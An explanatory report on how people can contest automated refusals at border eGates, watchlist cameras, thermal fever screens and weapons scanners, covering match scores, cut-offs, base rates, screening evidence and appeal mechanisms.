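# Contesting Automated Refusals at Gates, Borders and Service Points

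## What an automated refusal at a gate is and why it is hard to contest

An automated refusal at a gate is a computer system's decision that a person may not pass or use a service. The gate can be a border lane that compares travellers with their passports, a shop door with a camera that looks for people on a list, an office entrance with a thermal camera, or a benefits agency's login page that asks for a selfie. In each case, the system takes a measurement, compares it with a reference, and admits or refuses the person within seconds.

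Many of these gates use face recognition. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, describes it as a technology for identifying or verifying a person from measurable features of the face. To verify someone, the system compares them with a single record, such as a passport photo, to confirm the identity they claim (a one-to-one check). To identify someone, it compares them with every entry on a list (a one-to-many search). The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) expresses these two tasks as the questions "Are you who you claim to be?" and "Is this person known to us?" At a gate, the list is often a watchlist of people whom the operator wants to stop or report.

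A member of staff often stands between the machine and the person, so the operator may say that a human made the decision. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on automated decisions in US government, argues that if a loan officer is forbidden to approve anyone with a credit score of 580 or lower, the score decides the refusal even though the officer signs it. The same applies to a guard who turns away everyone for whom a tablet shows red.

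### One refusal, stage by stage

Hanneke Bruin, an invented traveller, reaches an automated exit lane fifty minutes before her flight closes. She lays her own, genuine passport on the reader and looks at the camera. The barrier stays shut and a screen displays "seek assistance". Five stages led to that message, and an error could have occurred at any of them.

The camera first captures her face, half of it in shadow because of low sun through the terminal windows. *Biometric recognition*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns that conditions around the camera can make a rejection more likely. Slides from the National Academies say that the most accurate algorithms reject genuine people at nearly equal rates across demographic groups when both images being compared are good, but that false rejections can become significant when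 an image is poor. Evidence of the fault would be the picture, with its time and lane number, alongside the other failures in that lane during the same hour.

Software then calculates a score for how alike the new picture and the passport photo are. Hanneke's passport is nine years old and she scores 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures the similarity of the two pictures, not the probability that she is Hanneke Bruin. To test it, a reviewer would need both pictures, the version of the software that ran that day, and ideally a second algorithm. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the reasoning behind a second opinion, using loans and exam cheating as examples. Suppose the same training process produces ten equally accurate models, and seven refuse a person whom three would admit. If the input data are right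 and the operator has no good grounds for thinking its own model superior, the chance that a model from this process departs from what the evidence warrants is at least the smaller of the two shares, here about 30 per cent. An operator that licenses one sealed product will seldom have the other nine models, so at most gates only the vendor could run this test.

The operator has set the cut-off at 0.62, so the system refuses her by a hundredth. Freiesleben and colleagues treat a cut-off as a choice about how much error to accept, and they distinguish two senses in which a decision can be correct. Let y be 1 if she is the passport holder and 0 if she is not. The normatively correct decision is y. The epistemically correct decision is 1 if the probability that y = 1, given the measurements, exceeds the cut-off, and 0 otherwise. Hanneke's refusal may be correct in the epistemic sense, but it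 is certainly wrong in the normative one. The evidence to ask for is the cut-off in force at that minute, the history of changes to it, and the rate of false rejections that the operator accepted when choosing it.

Even someone with a good score can be refused at the lookup, when the gate checks a database or a watchlist. A clerk may have mistyped a digit, the entry may concern someone with the same name, or a missing exit entry may make it look as if a visitor who left on time had overstayed. The evidence in such cases is the record itself, including its date and author, which can be compared with the boarding passes in Hanneke's bag.

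In the last step, the barrier stays shut and an officer reads a message on a monitor. If the message means "picture unusable, check by hand" and the officer takes it to mean "not the passport holder", the error is human, and it can be found only with a log of what the monitor displayed. Checks by hand also vary in reliability. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that whether reviewers spot a false match depends on the algorithm that produced it and on its security setting.

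All five faults look the same from Hanneke's side of the barrier, so she cannot tell whether to ask for a new photograph, a different algorithm or a corrected record.

### Two errors and the measures that describe them

A false rejection happens when a one-to-one check fails even though the person is who they say they are. A false match happens when the system treats two different people as the same person. At a passport lane, a false rejection stops an honest traveller and a false match lets an impostor through. At a watchlist camera, a false match stops an honest visitor. The ICO explains that lowering the cut-off for accepting a match raises the chance that an accepted match is between two different people. An operator who raises the cut-off at a passport lane will therefore turn away more people like Hanneke, while one who raises it at a shop door will stop fewer innocent customers but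 miss more of the people on the list.

The figures below are invented. The sensitivity, specificity, base rate and predictive value describe one evening at a concert hall with 10,000 visitors and a watchlist of 1,000 faces.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | Share of genuine people whom a one-to-one check turns away | 200 of 20,000 genuine travellers: 1% |
| False match rate | Share of comparisons between different people that come out as a match | 1 in 1,000,000 comparisons |
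| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the system flags | 9 of the 10 listed people who walk in: 90% |
| Specificity | Share of everyone else whom it correctly clears | 9,980 of 9,990 other visitors: 99.9% |
| Base rate | How common the thing sought is among the people screened | 10 of 10,000 visitors: 0.1% |
| Predictive value | Share of flagged people who really are what the system indicates | 9 of 19 flagged visitors: 47% |

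The hall's owner can truthfully advertise a specificity of 99.9 per cent even though more than half of the people the camera flags have done nothing. This happens because the base rate is low. Only ten people are wanted, and an error rate of 0.1 per cent among the 9,990 others produces about ten false alarms.

The risk of a false match also grows with the length of the list. If f is the false match rate for one comparison and N is the number of faces on the list, an innocent visitor's chance of matching somebody is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, which is close to N times f when that product is small. With 1,000 faces and a rate of one in a million, the chance is 0.1 per cent per visitor. With 10,000 faces it is about 1 per cent, and false alarms rise to roughly a hundred. If the same nine listed people trigger the camera, the predictive value drops to about 8 per cent. The formula assumes that every visitor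 runs the same risk, but the risk varies. According to the National Academies, even the best algorithms designed in Western countries and trained mostly on white faces have higher false match rates for certain demographic groups in one-to-one checks, though the rates are low in absolute terms, and one-to-many searches usually have the same pattern.

### Override, appeal, correction and redress

Contestability is the practical ability of a refused person to challenge the decision and have it changed. Hanneke might get any of several responses, and each can succeed while the others fail. In an override, a person at the gate reverses the machine's decision on the spot, as when an officer compares her face with her passport and opens the barrier. In an appeal, she later asks the border agency to review the refusal. In a correction, the agency repairs a faulty entry in its database. Redress covers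 whatever happens after the refusal, including review, correction, apology and compensation. An officer may let her through without fixing the wrong entry, which could get her stopped again on the way home. She may also win her appeal in full, but too late to use her ticket.

An override needs more than a person being present. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) recommends in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that a person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence be examined before concluding that they took part in a decision. In *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, Sarra (2020) argues that the right to contest an automated decision in European data protection law cannot be reduced to a right to human intervention or to a general objection to the result. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020) cite older research on procedural justice in *Fair and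 Responsible AI*, which found that people see an appeal to the original decision-maker as less fair than an appeal to a new one.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the word more narrowly, for information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and require only the weaker standard. In a one-to-one check the two standards nearly coincide, because the passport in Hanneke's hand both raises the doubt and, once an officer has looked at it, resolves it. A shopper whom a watchlist camera has mistaken for a thief is much worse off, because she has to show that she is not a person whose picture she has probably never seen.

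### What researchers ask of a contestable system

The Australian government included contestability in the ethical principles for AI that it proposed in 2019. For *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) read the 116 published submissions to the public consultation and analysed the 65 that dealt with challenges, appeals or remedies. Submitters disagreed on whether contestability is a principle in its own right or a means to accountability and fairness. Most wanted to use the channels that already exist for human decisions, such as internal complaints, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts, with a human reviewer.

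Lyons and colleagues used these submissions to set out the steps for contesting a decision. The person learns of the decision and of the right to contest it, receives an explanation, finds a way to get a review, and gets a new outcome. Before this, somebody must decide what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what kind of review follows. The evidence is limited because the submissions are opinions, mostly from universities and companies, with few from the people whom such systems refuse most often. Lyons and colleagues also assume there is time between the steps, but Hanneke has fifty minutes for all of them.

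Lyons and colleagues are wary of treating appeals as protection because the individual has to start them. Their example is Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, which matched welfare payments against tax returns and sent out debt notices automatically. A tribunal overturned individual debts while the scheme continued, and the government conceded only after a class action that the scheme was unlawful.

In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) distinguish explaining how a decision came about from contesting it, which establishes whether the operator followed the relevant rules. They propose that developers and lawyers translate the law into precise, checkable constraints, a "compliance contract", and that a challenge should trigger a check of the individual decision against it. In their airline pricing example, a constraint might be that cheaper seats must sell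 out before more expensive ones go on sale. The method needs a record of the inputs, the state of the world at the time, and the software version that made the decision.

At a gate, such a contract would catch an expired watchlist entry or an unauthorised change to the cut-off. It would not catch Hanneke's false rejection, because the score of 0.61 was below the cut-off of 0.62 and the system did what its specification required. To catch it, the contract would need another rule, such as requiring an officer to examine every rejected traveller within five minutes. Aler Tubella and colleagues concede that exhaustive records can interfere with privacy. This conflict is especially serious at a gate, where the most useful evidence is a stored photograph of the traveller's face.

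*Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) identifies gaps in the right to human intervention. It is unclear whether the right covers only decisions made without any human involvement. People may lack the information they need to use it, and the human who intervenes may have biases of their own. Almada proposes making contestability a requirement at every stage of a system's life. At a minimum, users and third parties must be able to "effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision" (quoted in *Designing for Contestation*, 2021).

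Kars Alfrink and colleagues later condensed this literature into a design framework with six development practices and five features: safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), the same group's follow-up, acknowledges that the framework has not been validated and gives practitioners too little guidance to apply it directly. Buyers of gates can use it as a checklist, but there is no evidence that meeting every item reduces wrongful refusals. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a shorter test of whether an affected person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial review, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms.

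### Why a gate differs from a loan or visa decision

Most of this thinking concerns loans, benefits and job applications. A refused loan applicant can read the letter, take advice and complain next week, but a refusal at a gate takes effect at once. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can challenge a system in real time if it operates faster than people can react, and gives trading bots and autonomous weapons as examples. A gate fits this description only in part. The score takes a moment, but Hanneke is still standing at the barrier, and for some minutes an override would fully correct the error. Those minutes are useful only if somebody with the power to open the barrier is within reach.

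After that the loss is permanent. A bank that reverses a refusal can still pay out the loan, but a border agency that admits its mistake on Tuesday cannot put Hanneke on Monday's flight, and a letter cannot undo a shopper's ejection in front of the neighbours. US constitutional law, as Landau and colleagues recall, requires an opportunity to be heard "at a meaningful time", and at a gate that time is very short.

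The refused person also rarely learns why. Reviews of automated decisions by US state governments, which Lyons and colleagues cite, found missing notices, inadequate explanations and too little information about appeals. Those agencies could have explained their decisions by letter, whereas a gate that shows only a red light gives no reason. This lack of information discourages people from complaining. In Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users whose posts or accounts had been restricted, 245 did not appeal, and some said they did not know how or expected no reply.

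Better explanations would be of limited help, because some people cannot change what caused the refusal. A lender can tell an applicant that an income $5,000 higher would have secured the loan, and the applicant can plan accordingly. Hanneke can step out of the sun and try again. But a person whom a watchlist camera has wrongly matched cannot change the face that triggered the match.

The operator holds nearly all the evidence, including the picture, the score, the cut-off, the list entry and the log. Huang and Grote note that the person who contests a decision has to find the error, while the institution may have reason to hide it because it can lose trust or money if the error is discovered. Vendors can also make a challenge harder by treating the workings of their software as a trade secret. Landau and colleagues recommend that government contracts forbid contractors to use such claims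 to obstruct a challenge.

Finally, several organisations share the decision, a problem that *From Stem to Stern* (2024) discusses in terms of AI value chains. The airport may run the lane, a vendor may supply the algorithm and a ministry may own the database. The airport can blame the database, the ministry can reply that it never told anyone to shut a barrier, and the vendor can point out that the airport chose the cut-off, and all three may be right. One of the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed proposed holding accountable whoever has the power to fix the problem or compensate for it. On that principle, the airport would answer to Hanneke first, because only it can open the barrier before the flight closes. It could settle the question of fault with the ministry and the vendor afterwards.

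## Checking that the sensor detects the right thing

Hanneke's lane compared a face with a photograph of a face. Other gates measure one thing to judge another, so they can refuse the wrong person even when the sensor works as designed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, airports, hospitals, schools and offices put infrared cameras at their entrances to keep out people who carried the virus, but the cameras measured skin temperature. Refusing someone on that basis assumes that warm skin means a raised body temperature, and that a raised body temperature means infection with the virus. A thermometer can show that the camera misread someone's body temperature, but a person with a fever from another cause needs a laboratory test to show that they don't have the virus.

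### From skin to body temperature

Every object above absolute zero emits infrared radiation, and a warmer object emits more. Human skin emits it at wavelengths of 2 to 20 micrometres, with a peak around 10, according to Khaksari, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) in *Review of the efficacy of infrared thermography for screening infectious diseases*. A thermal camera focuses this radiation on an array of detectors and converts each detector's signal into a temperature. The conversion is based on the Stefan–Boltzmann law, M = εσT⁴, where M is the power a surface radiates per unit of area, T is its temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant, and ε is the emissivity, the surface's output as a share of a perfect emitter's. For skin, ε is about 0.98.

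A fever changes the skin's radiation only slightly. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so warming skin by one degree from 34 °C (307 kelvin) increases its output by about 4/307, or 1.3 per cent. The camera has to detect that difference while its electronics drift, and the software has to separate the skin's radiation from radiation that reaches the lens from the air and surroundings.

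Skin is also cooler than the inside of the body, and the gap depends on where the camera looks. *Clinical evaluation of fever-screening thermography* (Zhou, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2020), a study by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the University of Maryland, reported face readings 1.2 to 2.8 °C below the temperature under the tongue. An operator can keep the skin reading and choose a low cut-off for that camera, such as 36.2 °C. Alternatively, the software can add an estimate of the gap and display a "body temperature". A guard can understand this figure more easily, but it hides an assumption that neither the guard nor the visitor can check.

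The preferred place to measure temperature is the inner corner of the eye, the inner canthus. The internal carotid artery supplies it and the skin there is thin, so it is usually the warmest and most stable part of the face. The forehead has a sparser blood supply, and moving air and evaporating sweat cool it more easily. When Zhou and colleagues looked for the hottest point in whole-face images, they found it at the inner eye in 59.5 per cent of cases, around the mouth in 21.7 per cent, and on the forehead, usually along the hairline, in 8.8 per cent.

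### What the standards ask for

Two international documents from 2017 apply this physiology to fever-screening cameras. IEC 80601-2-59 is a standard for the cameras' performance, and ISO/TR 13154 is a technical report with advice on installing and operating them.

Both treat the system as a camera plus a blackbody, a plate of known temperature that appears in the image beside the person's face. If the plate is at 35.0 °C and the camera reads 34.6 °C, the software adds 0.4 °C to every pixel. The plate's temperature should be known to within 0.3 °C and steady to within 0.1 °C, and the part of the image used for measurement should have at least 320 by 240 pixels. The room should be at 20 to 24 °C with a relative humidity of 10 to 50 per cent, and no draught or lamp should cool or warm the face. ISO/TR 13154 also recommends measuring one person at a time, at the inner corners of the eyes.

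### The best case and the busy entrance

Zhou and colleagues followed these documents closely. Between November 2016 and May 2018 they recruited 596 people at the university's health centre. Each person waited indoors for 15 minutes, then sat down, took off any glasses and moved their hair off their forehead. Two cameras stood 60 to 80 centimetres away, with a blackbody in the frame and a black cloth behind the person. The researchers had blocked the air vent. They averaged three frames into one image, took readings from 17 places on the face and compared them with oral temperatures. After discarding inconsistent oral readings and blurred images, they had data from 544 people for one camera and 540 for the other.

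The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen feverish person gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen person without fever. An AUC of 1 means that some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means that the reading is no better than chance. With fever defined as 37.5 °C or more, the hottest point on the whole face and the hottest point in a wide region around the eyes both gave 0.95 to 0.97. The hottest point on the forehead gave 0.86 to 0.87, and fixed spots on the forehead only 0.79 to 0.82. The narrow eye-corner reading, which follows ISO/TR 13154 most closely, reached only 0.88 and 0.92, and its difference from the forehead was not statistically significant, which weakens the case for the standards.

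Only 47 participants had a fever by this definition, and only 19 reached 38 °C. The whole-face reading caught all 19, but with so small a sample the true sensitivity could be as low as about 82 per cent. Nearly 94 per cent of the participants were between 18 and 30. Staff had to mark the points on the face by hand in about half of the images. Zhou and colleagues describe their results as a likely best case.

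Few entrances offer the conditions of a controlled test. In a 2020 letter, Pannu describes a test of thermal scanners in which participants sat for 15 minutes beforehand, wore no cosmetics or glasses and stayed in stable air, and adds that airports meet such conditions "rarely, if ever". Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of air travellers in which the hottest point of the face gave an AUC of 0.71. *An Overview of Thermal Infrared Imaging-Based Screenings during Pandemic Emergencies* (Perpetuini, Filippini and colleagues, 2021) reports that sensitivity at Tokyo's Narita airport ranged from 51 to 70 per cent and specificity from 64 to 82 per cent. It also reports a test which found forehead readings unsuitable at the door of a building in cold weather. A visitor's forehead is cold when she comes in from the frost, whether or not she is ill, and hot when she has run from the car park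 in July.

### Devices that pulled readings towards normal

Adams, Bucknall and Kouzani (2021) tested three camera systems for measuring body temperature, of the kinds then on sale, at Deakin University in Australia for *An initial study on the agreement of body temperatures*. Over five days in August 2020, 71 people took part in 107 rounds of measurement. Each person stood in front of each camera twice, for five seconds each time, and then used an oral thermometer. Everyone wore a mask, as state law required, and anyone who had just been outdoors waited five minutes before being measured.

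Two readings of the same person within half a minute could differ by more than the ±0.3 °C that two of the manufacturers claimed. The correlation with the oral thermometer was between 0.33 and 0.49, whereas Zhou and colleagues had reached 0.78 and 0.79 with their best reading. Part of that gap is because none of the volunteers reported a fever, and when everybody's temperature is nearly the same, small errors hide the real differences. Without volunteers who reported a fever, the study also could not measure how many feverish people the cameras would miss. But the sample does not explain the poor repeatability.

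One of the three systems, whose maker advertised that it could measure up to 30 people at once, gave nearly everybody a reading close to 36.6 °C. IPVM's *Nature Scientific Study Of Fever Cameras Confirms Accuracy Problems And 'Correction Algorithm'*, an article in a video surveillance trade publication, reports the researchers' conclusion that the device applied a correction that could move results into an acceptable range.

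IPVM had found the same pattern in its laboratory with a heated plate instead of a person. It tested seven devices that had come to market in 2020 without FDA clearance. The devices display a temperature only when they detect a face, so the testers set the plate into the forehead of a printed face and warmed it in steps from 35 to 40 °C. All seven displayed low temperatures as higher than they were and high temperatures as lower. They showed a surface temperature of 37 °C, which corresponds to about 38 °C inside the body, as 36.7 or 36.8 °C. Two FDA-cleared instruments aimed at the same plate tracked its temperature closely. The testers had only one unit of each model, and the air was more humid than the guidelines advise, but they used the cleared instruments at the same humidity.

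A fever screen that shows 36.6 °C for every visitor can look excellent in daily use. Hardly anyone at an office door has a fever, so the screen is nearly always right, and it never turns anyone away. Its specificity is close to 100 per cent, but its sensitivity is close to zero. A 2020 study in Pakistan, listed by Khaksari and colleagues, found similar results for a camera, which correctly cleared 98 per cent of people without a fever but caught 14 per cent of those with one.

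The adjustment can also change without notice. IPVM's *Dahua Rigs Fever Cameras, Covers Up* (2020) reports that Dahua, a large Chinese camera manufacturer, had built a "compensation algorithm" into its fever cameras and later greatly reduced its effect in a firmware update that had no release notes. Dahua did not answer IPVM's questions about it. Two identical cameras at neighbouring doors could therefore give the same person different readings if only one had the update. A buyer can guard against this by running the test with the plate and the printed face before signing the contract and after every update, and by logging the firmware version with each refusal.

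### What a second reading repairs

Suppose 10,000 people arrive and 50 have a fever. The camera has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, figures within the range of published studies. It correctly flags 40 of the 50 people with a fever and wrongly flags 995 of the 9,950 without one. Only 40 of the 1,035 flagged people have a fever, a predictive value of about 4 per cent.

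The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of people screened who have a fever. It was 8.6 per cent in the Maryland study and about 0.1 per cent at Taiwan's airports between 2007 and 2010. The table applies the same hypothetical camera to 10,000 people at each rate.

| Share with fever | Feverish people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
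| 8.6% (health centre, Maryland) | 860 | 688 | 914 | 172 | 43% |
| 0.5% (worked example) | 50 | 40 | 995 | 10 | 4% |
| 0.1% (Taiwanese airports) | 10 | 8 | 999 | 2 | 0.8% |

A second reading with an ear or oral thermometer clears almost all of the 995 people whom the camera flagged wrongly. Border staff in several places took such readings during the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus. *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003* (Bell, 2004), a review for the World Health Organization (WHO), gives the results. In mainland China the scanners flagged 4,070 arriving travellers, and an oral thermometer confirmed a fever in 351. In Taiwan it confirmed none of 1,211, and in Singapore 3,160 of 5,200. The thermometer reading fully overturns a wrong flag, provided that somebody offers the test. At two minutes each, testing the 1,035 people in the example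 would take more than 34 hours of staff time, so an operator with one guard and a long queue will be tempted to skip it and send people home.

The ten feverish people whom the camera missed never get a thermometer check. They get a green light and have no reason to complain, so an operator who counts complaints or overturned refusals learns nothing about them. If the device lowers high readings towards normal, as the seven devices IPVM tested in its laboratory did, the second check helps very little, because the device sends hardly anyone to it.

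Perpetuini and colleagues describe a partial remedy in which staff take a contact reading whenever the camera's result is too close to the cut-off, given the camera's known measurement error. This includes some people whose results fall just below the cut-off. Operators can also take the temperature of a random sample of the people the camera cleared. The sample has to be large, because with 10 missed cases among 8,965 cleared people, checking 1,000 of them would find about one.

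### Fever is not infection

Even with a perfect thermometer, the second inference, from fever to disease, could still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues quote an early figure of 73 per cent for the share of COVID-19 patients who had shown a fever. A camera that catches 80 per cent of fevers would catch at most about 58 per cent of these patients (0.80 × 0.73), plus a few without a fever whom it flagged by mistake. The real share is lower, because people travel while the disease is still incubating. Bell reports that 42 of 72 patients who brought SARS into another country developed symptoms only after entering. Travellers can also take medicine that lowers a fever.

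The border programmes below found very few infected people. In the dengue row, the flagged travellers are those whose fever an ear thermometer had confirmed.

| Programme | Method | Screened | Flagged | Infected people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, SARS, 2003 | Questionnaire | 1,172,986 | 2,889 | 0 |
| Canada, SARS, 2003 | Thermal scanners | 763,082 | 191 | 0 |
| United States, COVID-19, 2020 | Handheld thermometers and questions | 766,044 | 298 | 9 |
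| Taoyuan airport, Taiwan, dengue, 2011 | Thermal cameras, then ear thermometer | 11,663,768 | 11,324 | 74 |

The larger of the two Canadian counts in *Border Screening for SARS* (St. John, King and colleagues, 2005) comes from health notices with three questions about fever, breathing symptoms and contact with a patient. The scanners were a separate pilot in Toronto and Vancouver, and some travellers went through both. Nurses examined and cleared everyone flagged by either method. Five people with SARS had entered the country from March to May, before and around the start of the programme, and none of them had symptoms at the airport. St. John and colleagues expected about 1.1 cases per million travellers, a rate at which the predictive value of any such check is practically zero. The airport measures cost Can$7.55 million.

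Finding no cases among flagged travellers could mean that no infected travellers arrived. Taiwan has better evidence because it quarantined arrivals from affected areas and so learned whether they fell ill. Bell reports that 21 of these 80,813 people turned out to have probable or suspected SARS. The scanners had detected none of them on entry. Temperature checks did somewhat better inside China, where screening of 13.8 million travellers entering or leaving Beijing identified 12 people with probable SARS, ten of them on domestic flights.

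The US programme of 2020 is weaker evidence about cameras than its size suggests. *Risk Assessment and Management of COVID-19 Among Travelers* (Dollard, Griffin and colleagues, 2020) describes three steps: officers picked out travellers from listed countries, screeners took their temperature with a handheld infrared thermometer and asked about symptoms and exposure, and a medical officer assessed those who gave cause for concern. Of the 298 people referred, 278 had symptoms, but only 48 had a measured fever. Doctors had 35 of the 298 tested, and nine had the virus. Five of those nine had a measured fever and eight had reported one, so the questions identified at least as many of these cases as the thermometers did.

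The programme found one case per 85,000 travellers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the agency in charge, transferred about $57 million to the Department of Homeland Security for the operation, or more than $6 million for each case found, not counting the CDC's own costs. The programme certainly missed infections. Another 14 travellers with COVID-19 were identified in other ways, and most of the people referred were never tested. Dollard and colleagues concluded that screening for symptoms is ineffective at finding cases, and the programme ended on 14 September 2020.

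Thermal cameras have had their best result with dengue, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. At Taiwan's Taoyuan airport, a camera raises an alarm when it reads a skin temperature above 36 °C. An officer then measures the traveller's ear temperature, and anyone at 38 °C or above fills in a questionnaire. Those who come from countries with dengue also give a blood sample. Su, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical and epidemiological characteristics of imported dengue fever among inbound passengers*, found that officers tested about 30,000 people this way between 2007 and 2012 and detected 583 with dengue, 46 per cent of the imported cases that Taiwan recorded. The true share was probably lower, since nobody counts infected travellers who never see a doctor.

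Even here, most feverish travellers did not have the disease. Kuan and Chang (2012), in *Airport sentinel surveillance and entry quarantine for dengue infections*, calculated a predictive value of 2.36 per cent for 2007 to 2010. That figure covers only people who had given blood after an ear thermometer confirmed their fever, so it leaves out the false alarms that the thermometer had already cleared. If Taiwan had turned back everyone with a confirmed fever, more than 97 of every 100 people tested would have lost their journey over an illness other than dengue. The blood test let officers pick out the travellers who had dengue, which a tablet on a stand at an office door cannot do.

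### What recent reviews conclude and what remains in favour

In their review *Clinical Use of Infrared Thermography*, Wnuk-Scardaccione and Bilski (2026) report that thermal cameras detect roughly 60 to 90 per cent of fevers, and that many airport and venue programmes had no standard procedure, no calibration and no validated cut-off. Bubar, Middleton and colleagues (2025), in *A fundamental limit to the effectiveness of traveller screening with molecular tests*, cite evidence that symptom screening does little to delay the spread of a disease between regions, and note that even laboratory tests had mixed success in screening travellers for COVID-19. In its guideline on epidemic and pandemic influenza, WHO (2026) strongly recommends against symptom screening on entry or exit, including temperature checks, although it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

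Governments still use the cameras. In January 2026, after India had confirmed two cases of the Nipah virus, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Pakistan started temperature checks at airports. Arab News' *WHO does not recommend airport screening for Nipah* (2026) quotes experts who saw the checks as more about reassurance than science. Singapore stopped its checks on 23 February, and its Communicable Diseases Agency (CDA, 2026) reported no cases in Singapore linked to the outbreak. With only two confirmed cases abroad, infected travellers were so unlikely that the checks could not have shown whether the cameras were useful. For Ebola, which can incubate for up to 21 days, a column summarised by One Health Trust (2026) recommends spending the money on training hospitals to recognise patients who have recently travelled.

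Adding technology to the gate has not yet produced better evidence of accuracy. Since 2021, Seychelles International Airport has used a walk-through corridor that combines temperature checks, face recognition and automated risk scores. *Feasibility of AI-driven disease surveillance systems at international airports in sub-Saharan Africa*, a July 2026 review, found no peer-reviewed figures on the system's false alarms, missed cases or detected infections.

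A visible check may still be useful if it persuades ill people to stay at home. Bell mentions anecdotes of this from exit screening in 2003, and Dollard and colleagues think that the US measures as a whole may have discouraged people with symptoms from flying. Counts of detected cases leave out travellers who stayed at home, so the low yields in the table neither support nor refute this claim, and nobody in these programmes measured deterrence.

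Thermal cameras are also a cheap way to choose whom to test. Kuan and Chang found that dengue cases at the airport rose and fell with the total number of imported cases, and that imported cases preceded outbreaks within Taiwan by one to two months, which gives health officers time to act against mosquitoes. *Epidemiological characteristics of imported influenza viruses at Shanghai entry–exit ports* describes a similar use of infrared scanners, a manual recheck and a throat swab to track influenza. An early-warning system still works if it misses a fairly constant share of cases, but a gate that is supposed to keep a building free of infection fails whenever it misses one.

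The measurement can also improve. Zhou and colleagues showed that careful set-up helps, and *Graph–Tabular Latent Fusion for Non-Contact Body Temperature Prediction from Thermal Facial Landmarks*, from June 2026, describes software trained to estimate body temperature from several points on the face. Raising specificity from 90 to 99 per cent would cut the 995 wrong flags in the example to about 100, but infected people without a fever would still get through.

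If an operator decides to screen anyway, this evidence supports using a flag only to prompt a second check. The flagged person should be given a seat indoors, wait about 15 minutes and have their temperature taken with a contact thermometer. They should be refused entry only if the fever is confirmed. The notice at the door should say that the check looks for fever, and it should not promise a virus-free building, because the sensor cannot ensure that.

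### Weapons scanners

Weapons scanners also detect a substitute for what they are meant to find. Evolv, a US company, sells gates that people walk through without emptying their pockets. The gate emits low-frequency electromagnetic fields, and software analyses the response for objects that resemble weapons. The sensor responds to metal and shape, so a laptop or a water bottle can set it off.

New York City tried the scanners at subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. Police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. Only about 4 per cent of scans produced a false alarm, but 91 per cent of the 130 alarms were false. Police did not say how many of the knives were illegal to carry, so the share of alarms that justified a search may have been smaller than the remaining 9 per cent. The trial could not show how many weapons the scanners missed, because that would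 have required searching people they had cleared. In an earlier trial at Jacobi Medical Center, a Bronx hospital, about 85 per cent of alarms were false, according to the local news site Hell Gate.

Schools were among Evolv's main customers. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused the company of falsely claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. Its complaint described school scanners that had reacted to laptops and binders but missed a knife that was then used to stab a student. Under the settlement, Evolv may not make such claims without evidence, and it had to let certain school customers cancel their contracts.

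A guard can resolve a false alarm by looking in the bag, usually within a minute, so the alarm is easier to contest than a reading from a thermal camera whose operator has no thermometer. The pupil still has to open her bag in front of classmates, and may have to do so every morning if the same binder keeps setting off the scanner. Staff who find almost nothing but binders and laptops may also stop expecting weapons, search less carefully and miss a real one.

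## Setting the cut-off at a face recognition gate

Unlike a thermal camera, a passport lane tests almost exactly what its operator wants to know, which is whether the passport belongs to the traveller. Most of its face-matching errors come from poor pictures and the operator's choice of cut-off.

### From the passport to the barrier

Britain has used such lanes, which it calls eGates, since 2008. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024) reports what the country's chief inspector of borders found when inspecting them at three airports in 2023, when British ports had 293 of them.

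The traveller lays an open passport on a reader, which copies the photo stored in the chip. A camera takes a new picture, and software looks for a face and aligns it. A neural network then turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template. Developers train such networks on very large sets of pictures, adjusting them until pictures of one person give similar templates and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The gate scores how similar the two templates are and compares the score with the cut-off. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows that a system can also include quality control, which calls for a new picture when the first is poor, and attack detection, which tries to spot tricks such as a photograph held up to the lens.

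A good score does not always open the barrier, because the gate may also need to confirm that the traveller has permission to enter. Border Force, which runs the British gates, assigns officers to three posts: watching the queue, monitoring the gates on a screen with some power to intervene, and seeing the people the gates did not let through.

Some British airports now offer what *Guide to faster travel through the UK border* calls contactless travel, in which eligible passengers pass the eGates without showing a passport. The gate must then compare them with a picture from a source other than the passport chip, and a refused passenger cannot show that picture to an officer. At a login page, people often photograph an identity card, and software has to judge whether the card is real, so a person can fail before any software has analysed her face. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS)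 tested seven products that make this check in 2025. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one vendor met the target for wrongly accepted documents and a different one met the target for wrongly rejected documents.

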